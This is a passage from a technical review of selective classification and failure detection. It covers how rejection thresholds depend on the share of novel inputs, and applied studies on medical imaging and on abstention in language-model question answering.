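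Heng and Soh write that their methods also outperform all the others on the ResNet-50, but softmax confidence had the best result on sketches. On Amazon product reviews with shifted text, the AURC was 139 for softmax confidence, 141 for the margin, and 136 for the best combination.

The gain from the new distances was larger when Heng and Soh replaced the shifted images with novel ones. These tests count both misclassified ImageNet photos and novel images as failures, as in the combined problem. Averaged over four novel sets, the AURC on EVA was 82.0 for softmax confidence, 68.0 for the margin and 57.0 for Δ-MDS. Adding the margin to Δ-MDS did not lower the AURC here, which was 57.5.

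### Disagreements about goals and about facts

Whether the 700 correct labels should count as cases to accept depends partly on the goal. For someone sorting a photo collection, a right answer is useful however unusual the photo is. An operator who has promised to use a landing system only in approved conditions may have to reject a right answer outside those conditions. The penalty for a rejection is also a choice, and in the opening example it determines which of the two blanket policies does less harm.

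Other disagreements are about facts and can be tested. The results of Guérin and colleagues count against the claim that novelty detection is a good enough proxy for error detection. Experiments with softmax confidence and the margin give some support to the claim that scores can separate right from wrong labels under shift, but the results vary with the network and the kind of shift.

The cautious designer's main factual doubt is whether performance on known shifts carries over to unknown ones. A tester could choose the score and threshold using blurred and noisy photos, then apply them unchanged to drawings and to photos from a new camera. The tester would record how many right and wrong labels the system accepts in each group, then repeat the test with other kinds of shift held out. If the error rate among accepted labels stayed close to the expected rate across groups, it would be harder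 to justify rejecting every shifted input on the grounds that performance on new shifts is unknown. Any contractual or legal limit on where the system may operate would still apply.

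## Setting the threshold when the share of novel inputs is unknown

Jaeger and colleagues observe that research on failure detection often neglects the last step, choosing the threshold. This choice is difficult because the error rate at any threshold depends on π, the share of novel inputs, which can change even when the classifier, score and threshold stay the same.

### How the error rate moves with π

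Let a be the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts, w the share of familiar inputs that it accepts and labels wrongly, and v the share of novel inputs that it accepts. If every failure counts as 1, the formula for selective risk from the section on measurement becomes

R(π) = [(1 − π) · w + π · v] / [(1 − π) · a + π · v].

Suppose the pet classifier has a = 85%, w = 4% and v = 30%. The table gives the results for 10,000 photos.

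| Share of novel photos | Accepted, familiar and wrong | Accepted, novel | All accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 0 | 8,500 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 396 | 30 | 8,445 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 380 | 150 | 8,225 | 6.4% |
| 20% | 320 | 600 | 7,400 | 12.4% |
| 50% | 200 | 1,500 | 5,750 | 29.6% |

Setting R(π) equal to a target risk R* and solving for π gives the largest share of novel inputs that the system can tolerate:

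π/(1 − π) = (R* · a − w) / (v · (1 − R*)).

The limit is 14.3% for a target of 10%, but only 0.9% for a target of 5%. A designer who measured 4.7% on familiar validation photos and promised 5% would break that promise if one photo in a hundred showed a car or a fox.

### The best score moves too

As the theory section showed, the weight on g(x) also depends on π when the aim is the lowest expected loss. If the loss is 1 for any accepted failure, 0.4 for rejecting a familiar photo and 0 for rejecting a novel one, the optimal system rejects a photo when r(x) + π/(1 − π) · g(x) exceeds 0.4. Here is that sum for the four photos from the theory section.

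| Photograph | r(x) | g(x) | π = 5% | π = 20% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in good light | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Rabbit half hidden in grass | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Small dog in a costume | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Plush toy dog | 0.02 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

When 5% or 20% of inputs are novel, the system should reject only the rabbit. At 50%, it should also reject the dog and the toy. The toy then has the highest sum, so moving the threshold alone is not enough.

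Underestimating or overestimating the share of novel inputs increases the loss. Consider 100 familiar photos that look like the toy, two of which the classifier mislabels. If half of all inputs are novel, 100 novel photos also look like the toy, so accepting the whole group gives a loss of 102, while rejecting it gives a loss of 40. A designer who had assumed a 5% share would accept the group and incur 62 more than necessary. If the true share is 5%, only about five novel photos look like the toy, and accepting the group gives a loss of about 7. A designer who had assumed 50% would reject the group and incur a loss of 40, about 33 more than necessary.

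Xia and Bouganis found the same dependence when they compared scores on their ResNet-50. They first varied the share of novel images with both kinds of failure weighted equally, then varied the weight with the share fixed at one half. Softmax confidence was best when misclassified images made up most of the risk. Other scores did better as novel images became more common or were weighted more heavily. SIRC with entropy and the residual improved on softmax confidence most consistently, and did worse only when misclassified images made up most of the risk.

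They present these results as curves, but we can estimate where the curves cross from their published acceptance rates. At the thresholds below, every score accepts 95% of correct predictions, so the score that accepts fewer failures has the lower risk. The last three columns follow from the network's error rate of 19% and the formula for R(π).

| Score | Misclassified images accepted | Novel images accepted, mean of nine sets | Risk, π = 0 | Risk, π = 10% | Risk, π = 50% |
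|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% | 11.4% | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 34.4% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 14.7% | 18.3% | 38.7% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% | 40.8% |

SIRC overtakes softmax confidence when about 2.6% of inputs are novel. Energy needs about 30% and ViM about 49%.

These crossing points also depend on the kind of novel input, so a designer who knew π exactly could still choose the wrong score. When the novel images come only from classes similar to ImageNet-200, SIRC's crossing point rises from 2.6% to about 31%, and ViM does worse at every share of novel inputs. Xia and Bouganis similarly report that Energy and ViM clearly beat softmax confidence when novel images were common and far from the training data, but were always worse when novel images were close to it.

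### Thresholds from familiar data alone

One way to avoid π is to set the threshold for a fixed recall of correct predictions, such as 95%, on labelled familiar data.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from ranks in a validation sample, can set the exact chance of rejecting a correctly labelled input. For example, the threshold could be the 50th lowest score among 999 correctly labelled validation photos. If the next correctly labelled photo comes from the same distribution and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, whatever the network or the scoring method.

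This guarantee limits how many correct answers the system rejects, but not how many wrong ones it accepts. If the pet classifier is right on 90% of familiar photos, the threshold in the first table accepts 81 of every 90 correct labels. Its recall is 90% in every row, while the risk rises from 4.7% to 29.6%. No amount of familiar data can limit this risk without further assumptions. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns only from familiar inputs can reliably come close to the best combined rule for every possible novel distribution.

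Shifted inputs, such as the sketches in Averly and Chao's tests, also break the guarantee, because they do not come from the validation distribution.

### Posing the problem without π

The 2024 formulation by Franc and colleagues, which sets a minimum acceptance rate for familiar inputs, does not depend on π. Its objective is a weighted sum of the error rate among accepted familiar inputs and the share of novel inputs accepted, and neither depends on how many inputs are familiar or novel. With α = 0.5, the pet system's objective is 0.5 · 0.047 + 0.5 · 0.30 = 0.174 in every row of the first table.

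The rule stays optimal for the stated objective as π changes, but users still experience the error rates in the table. Choosing α also implicitly assumes a share of novel inputs. With a minimum acceptance rate of 85%, the seemingly neutral α of 0.5 puts a weight of 0.85 on g(x), which is the right weight in the expected-cost rule above when 46% of inputs are novel. For a share of 5%, the designer would have to choose an α of about 0.06. The formulation therefore suits a designer who can say how bad it is to accept a given share of novel inputs, but not one who only knows the cost of each failure.

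### A budget for all rejections

Narasimhan and colleagues limit the share of all inputs that are rejected. An operator can check this limit without any labels, but rejected novel inputs count toward it just as rejected familiar ones do. At its threshold, the pet system rejects 15% of familiar photos and 70% of novel ones, so if a share π of photos is novel, it rejects 0.15 · (1 − π) + 0.70 · π of all photos. This total rises from 15% to 42.5% as π goes from zero to one half.

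To stay within a 15% budget, the system must lower its threshold as novel photos become more common. The next table uses invented acceptance rates for two lower thresholds. The first accepts 90% of familiar photos and 42% of novel ones, with w at 5.5%. The second accepts 95% of familiar photos and 62% of novel ones, with w at 7.5%.

| Share of novel photos | Familiar photos rejected | Novel photos rejected | All photos rejected | Selective risk | Risk at the original threshold |
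|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | – | 15.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 58% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 38% | 14.9% | 28.0% | 17.2% |

The budget makes the system more permissive just when it receives more inputs that it should reject. Once more than 15% of the photos are novel, even a perfect novelty detector would have to let some through. A fixed budget makes sense if the operator cannot check more cases, but the operator may then need to switch the system off when π is high.

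### Estimating π from the acceptance rate

Franc and colleagues write the total acceptance rate as (1 − π) · a + π · v. Rearranging this gives an estimate of the share:

π = (a − observed acceptance rate) / (a − v).

If the pet system accepts 82.25% of its recent photos, the estimated share of novel inputs is (0.85 − 0.8225)/(0.85 − 0.30) = 5%. With 1,000 photos, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 percentage points, so small shares are hard to measure. A jump from 5% to 30% is easy to detect with only 200 photos, because it lowers the acceptance rate by almost 14 points, or about five standard errors. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with a margin of three standard errors takes about 1,700 photos.

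The main weakness of this estimate is that the designer has to take v from an earlier set of novel inputs. Suppose the new ones are foxes, and the system accepts 60% of them instead of 30%. At a true share of 5%, the acceptance rate is 83.75% and the estimated share is 2.3%. The designer would calculate a risk of 5.5% when the true risk is 8.1%. If the system accepted novel and familiar photos equally often, the acceptance rate would stay the same however many novel ones arrived, so the most dangerous novel inputs are the hardest to detect this way.

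The estimate can also be too high. If blur lowers the acceptance rate for familiar photos from 85% to 80% and no photo is novel, the formula still gives a novel share of 9%. If a is still correct, setting v to zero gives a lower limit for π, but there is no matching upper limit. For an acceptance rate of 82.25%, the lower limit is 3.2%.

### Estimating π from an unlabelled mixture

Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the share without assuming a value for v. They train a model to tell labelled familiar inputs from unlabelled inputs collected during use, which gives an estimate of the ratio between the two densities. Because the unlabelled inputs are a mixture, this ratio is

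p_mix(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · g(x).

Where novel inputs never occur, g(x) is zero and the ratio equals 1 − π. The method estimates π, the share of novel inputs, by averaging the ratio over a sample of inputs that are certain to come from this region. If the average is 0.8, the estimated share is 20%.

If the sample is not clean, the estimate is too low. If g(x) averages 0.1 over the sample, a true share of 20% is estimated as 18%. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest using either typical training examples or a random selection of familiar ones, and they used a random selection in their experiments. A random selection can make the estimate much too low, because the average of g(x) over random familiar inputs equals the share of novel inputs that fall where familiar inputs can also occur. If half of the novel photos fall there, a true share of 20% is estimated as 10%. If all of them do, the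 estimate is zero even when the model has learned the ratio perfectly.

The damage to the rejection rule can be smaller than the damage to the estimate. The novelty term in the expected-cost rule is

π/(1 − π) · g(x) = [p_mix(x) / p_in(x)] / (1 − π) − 1.

For a photo with a ratio of 1.8, the term is 1.25 at the true share of 20% and 1.00 at an estimate of 10%, so underestimating the share by half lowers the term by only a fifth. This holds if the system keeps receiving the same mixture as in the unlabelled sample.

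Franc and colleagues fit a similar model in which the share is an extra parameter. They state that any such estimate can work only if the novel distribution is not itself a mixture of the familiar distribution and something else. If 30% of novel photos were distributed exactly like familiar ones, no method could tell the two apart without labels, and a true novel share of 20% would appear as 14%.

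They also varied the share of novel images in the unlabelled sample, using ImageNet as the familiar data. The test data always had equal numbers of familiar and novel images. The table gives the area, in per cent, under the curve of their combined objective against the acceptance rate for familiar images. Lower values are better. The last column gives the best result from existing scores, chosen and tuned on the test data.

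| Novel images | 10% novel | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Best existing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 17.2 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| NINCO (near) | 12.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Textures (far) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 9.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

(For 50%, the paper's own comparison lists slightly lower values, such as 5.9 for SSB-Hard, but these match its results with the weight tuned on test images. The table uses the untuned ones.)

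When only a tenth of the unlabelled images were novel, the method performed worse than the best existing scores on three of the five sets, including both near ones. Franc and colleagues expect it to fail as the share approaches zero, because the sample then contains almost no information about novel inputs. Many real systems probably operate with a share that low. The experiment doesn't separate errors in the estimated share from errors in the estimate of g(x).

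The unlabelled novel images in this experiment came from the same dataset as the novel images in the test. Narasimhan and colleagues tried both matching and different datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Their mixture-based rule had the lowest AURC on five of seven novel sets when the datasets matched, although only 10% of the unlabelled sample was novel. When the datasets differed, it was best in three of ten tests, although 90% of the sample was novel. An estimate based on one kind of novel input may therefore be of little use when another kind appears.

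### An upper limit in place of an estimate

A designer who cannot estimate π may still be able to limit it. The risk R(π) rises with both π and v, so the worst case is the highest plausible share combined with a system that accepts every novel input. Setting v = 1 gives

R ≤ [(1 − π) · w + π] / [(1 − π) · a + π].

For the pet system, this is 5.8% if at most 1% of photos are novel, 10.3% if at most 5% are, and 15.7% if at most 10% are. Computing the bound requires values of a and w that still hold when the system is in use, but no knowledge of the novel inputs.

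People can set the upper limit on the share of novel inputs by checking a random sample of all inputs, including rejected ones. If the true share is 5%, a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. This is a third of the standard error of the estimate from the acceptance rate, and the sample estimate does not depend on v. If people check 300 random photos and all of them show a dog, a cat or a rabbit, the share of novel photos is below 1% with 95% confidence. The pet system's error rate is then below 5.8% with the same confidence, as long as the mix of photos stays the same.

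## Applied studies: medical images and question answering

Most of the tests so far use photographs of everyday objects, and the researchers decide which novel inputs to add and how many. In a hospital, the task determines the images, the differences between sites and the consequences of an error. Studies of medical imaging and question answering can therefore test which laboratory findings hold in practice.

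### Nine scores on six kinds of medical image

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared how well nine confidence scores catch misclassified images. They tested only inputs they regarded as familiar, because they expect a deployed system to receive mostly such inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first four datasets and disease-detection AUROC for the last two.

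| Dataset | Task | One network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | colon tissue, 9 classes | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| TissueMNIST | kidney cells, 8 classes | 66.3 | 68.2 |
| OrganAMNIST | organs on abdominal CT, 11 classes | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| BUSI | breast ultrasound: normal, benign or malignant | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| RSNA | pneumonia on chest X-rays | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| EyePACS | sight-threatening retinal disease | 89.9 | 91.8 |

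The scores included softmax confidence, Doctor, dropout, ensembles and ConfidNet. Two others, Laplace and SWAG, average over plausible versions of the network's weights, and DUQ measures the distance to the centre of each class. TrustScore is the distance to the nearest training image outside the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest one inside it.

No score consistently beat softmax confidence. This also held for the scores tested on two other architectures. Ensembles were more accurate on all six datasets but not consistently better at ranking their own errors. TrustScore did well on most datasets but poorly on TissueMNIST and RSNA, where the classes were less clearly separated in the feature space. DUQ needs a specially trained network, whose accuracy on BUSI was only 56.1%. The BUSI results are also the least certain, because the test set has about 156 scans and the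 ordinary network mislabels only about 40.

Softmax confidence was still far from reliable. Bernhardt and colleagues report AUROCs above 75% on every dataset, but many errors were still accepted at a threshold that rejects 20% of correct predictions. By a rough calculation, an AUROC of 75% means that about 45% of errors are accepted at that threshold, if the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width. For 1,000 images and the accuracy on TissueMNIST, the system would accept about 530 correct labels and 153 wrong ones. This would lower the error rate from 34% to 22%, but 133 correct labels would be rejected.

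They also show why good calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, does not guarantee good error detection. In their simulation, one model's confidence equals its true chance p of being right, and another's is 0.9 + 0.1 · p. The second is badly overconfident, but the two models rank their predictions identically and both have an AUROC of 82%.

Calibration matters once a system adds a novelty term. The overconfident model estimates r(x) at exactly one tenth of its true value, so using that estimate in the weighted sum ranks inputs as if the weight on g(x) were ten times larger. A designer who tested softmax confidence alone would not notice the problem.

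### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

For pneumonia and retinal disease, Bernhardt and colleagues set the classification cut-off so that 20% of healthy validation cases were labelled positive. With this cut-off, softmax confidence is the probability of the chosen label, which can be below one half.

Suppose the cut-off for pneumonia is a probability of 0.3. An X-ray at 0.31 gets the label "pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.31, and one at 0.29 gets "healthy" with a confidence of 0.71. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would reject the first at a much lower confidence threshold than the second.

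That order is right if every wrong label is equally bad. But a cut-off of 0.3 makes sense only if a missed pneumonia is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The two labels then have almost the same expected loss, 0.69 and 0.68, so a radiologist should see both cases or neither. In such tasks r(x) should be the expected loss, which the theory of Franc and colleagues allows, and not the error probability.

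### New hospitals and new mixes of disease

Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz, Frouin, Morard and Buvat, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts*, which found that no single score was best in all settings. FD-Shifts supports this finding, since the Mahalanobis score did worse than softmax confidence on medical images from other clinics but ranked first in several tests with new classes.

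The network that performs best on one hospital's data may not perform best on another's. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 at detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and their ranking reversed on data from another source. Maps of the image regions behind the DenseNet's confident predictions showed that it relied mainly on the upper right lung, both when it was right and when it raised a false alarm. The network may therefore have learned where pneumothorax tended to appear in its training data, which could explain the reversal. One reversal can't show how often this happens, but it is enough to make testing at a single hospital an unsafe way to choose a network.

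A shift can change how common each disease is without changing how the images look. Kalita and Singh found that networks trained on retinal scans made many wrong predictions that stayed the same under slight changes to the scans. Part of the cause was that the diseases occurred at different rates in the training and test sets. Correcting for this difference removed about 40% of the gap between the networks' consistency and their accuracy.

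A change in how common a disease is can have a large effect on r(x). Suppose half of the training scans show the disease, but only 5% of a clinic's scans do. A scan that gets a well-calibrated probability of 0.90 for the disease under the training mix has a true probability of only 0.32 at the clinic, so the disease label is wrong about two times in three. Knowing how common the disease is at the clinic would help, but a novelty signal would not, because the scan looks like any other scan of its class.

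*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tested detectors on a related task, using a model in clinical use that outlines the liver on CT scans and data from 73 sites in eight countries. It counted the model's actual failures, such as on a scan with extensive metastases, instead of defining certain diseases or scanners as novel. Methods that required training did best. This differs from the result for classifiers, though one softmax value indicates less about the quality of an outline than about the certainty of a label.

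The liver study also describes the practical difficulty of finding enough failures to set a threshold. If a model fails on 2% of scans, a reviewer has to check about 5,000 scans to find 100 failures. Even with 100 failures, an estimate that the detector catches 90% of them has a standard error of three percentage points. If an update to the model makes the threshold unsuitable, the review has to start again.

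A hospital that wants to add a novelty signal could test it the way *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests saliency maps, which highlight the regions that influenced a prediction. That study compares two weighted combinations of scores, one with the extra signal and one without. The difference in their AUROC measures how much the signal adds to the scores the hospital already has.

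### Learning when to answer unfamiliar questions

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) is an early study of rejection under shift for text. The system reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. Unfamiliar questions came from other datasets, such as those about news articles or trivia. Every question had an answer in its passage, so these inputs were shifted, not novel.

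Kamath, Jia and Liang did not want the system to reject a question merely for being unfamiliar, since it could answer many of these correctly. Instead they trained a second model, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether the answer was right:

1. Train BERT-base, a language model of that period, on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages.
2. Take 1,600 other SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, and record which ones BERT answers correctly.
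3. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict this from seven numbers: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities.
4. Test on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from a third dataset that neither model has seen.

They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the second and third datasets from a group of five. The table gives the average percentage of test questions that the system could answer at a fixed accuracy.

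| Rejection rule | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Softmax confidence, BERT also trained on second dataset | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and second dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9 | 66.6 |

At 80% accuracy, the full calibrator answered 7.8 percentage points more questions than softmax confidence. Training a calibrator on familiar questions alone accounted for about 5.4 of these points, and adding the second dataset accounted for 2.4. The full calibrator closed 29% of the gap to a perfect ranking at 80% accuracy and 18% at 90%.

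Averaging the softmax probabilities over 30 dropout samples, without a calibrator, did slightly better, answering 57.5% of questions at 80% accuracy. That takes 30 times the computation, whereas the random forest takes little to train and run.

The experiment trained the calibrator on one shift and tested it on another, which is close to the test a cautious designer would want. The results show that a ranking learned this way can carry over to a different shift. They don't show that a threshold can, because the figures give the coverage available at 80% accuracy on the test questions, not the accuracy at a threshold fixed beforehand.

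### Wrong answers and questions without an answer

A version of the combined problem arises in language models. A model can answer an answerable question wrongly or invent an answer to a question that has none. The second failure resembles an image classifier labelling a car as a dog because it has no class for cars. Lei and colleagues' benchmark counts both failures in one utility score, while *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sets a separate limit for each.

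The models have 2 to 14 billion parameters and use two scores, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is correct. A threshold on answerability alone could not keep wrong answers within a 50% limit on the two smallest models, where the upper confidence bounds were 56% and 61%. On the larger models, the bounds were 31% to 47%. Correct and wrong answers had largely overlapping answerability scores.

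The proposed rule, Factorized Abstention, answers only if both scores reach their thresholds. The study chooses the thresholds on one set of questions and checks both limits on a second set, with 95% confidence for each, so the chance that either limit fails is at most 10%. It then measures the rule's performance on a third set. Using separate sets avoids the main fault in the earlier two-threshold experiments, which tuned their thresholds on the test data.

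The guarantee covers only questions from the same mixture, and a 50% limit on wrong answers is too loose for most uses. The failure of the answerability score is also not evidence against a single threshold on a weighted sum of both scores.

*MuninAI* (2026) tests a system that gives a language model tools for working from a collection of sources. Some test questions have a source in the collection, some have had their source removed, and some cite fabricated references. The system almost always declined to answer the last two kinds. Its error rate on the questions it answered was 10.4%, compared with 51.8% for the model alone, but its coverage was lower, at 62.8% compared with 84.4%.

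The full system answers fewer questions than the bare model and is more accurate, but rejection explains only part of the improvement. Per 1,000 questions, the bare model gives about 407 right answers and 437 wrong ones, and the full system gives 563 right and 65 wrong. Rejection cannot produce the 156 additional right answers, so the system must also have improved the answers themselves.

*AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, from The Decoder, reports on RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, and Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases over to a person.

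With 10 points per case, a model that answered everything at full confidence and got 60% right would score 400. If it declined 40 of its 80 wrong answers, it would score 800 with no more medical knowledge. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better by declining more often, especially open-weight models and those built for medicine. The scoring rewards answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, which implies that a wrong diagnosis is only twice as bad as a referral. A clinic might set that ratio much higher. The test also concerns wrong diagnoses, so it gives little indication of how the models would treat an image that is not a medical scan.

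### After the rejection

These studies test systems on cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. The liver study comes closest to practice because its model was in clinical use, but it only compares detectors. None of these studies follows patients under a rejection rule, although some triage systems already refer uncertain cases automatically, as Bernhardt and colleagues point out.

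Selective risk does not count errors on rejected cases. Suppose a system accepts 800 of 1,000 scans and mislabels 4% of those, while a radiologist reads the other 200 and misreads 10%. Together they make 52 errors, 32 by the system and 20 by the radiologist. Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that wrong predictions can mislead even expert readers. If seeing the system's rejected predictions raised the radiologist's error rate to 20%, the total would rise to 72, but the selective risk would still be 4%.

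A prospective trial could measure this by randomly choosing which readers see the rejected label. Experts would also need to check a random sample of the accepted scans, because nobody reviews those scans in ordinary use and their errors may go unnoticed until much later.
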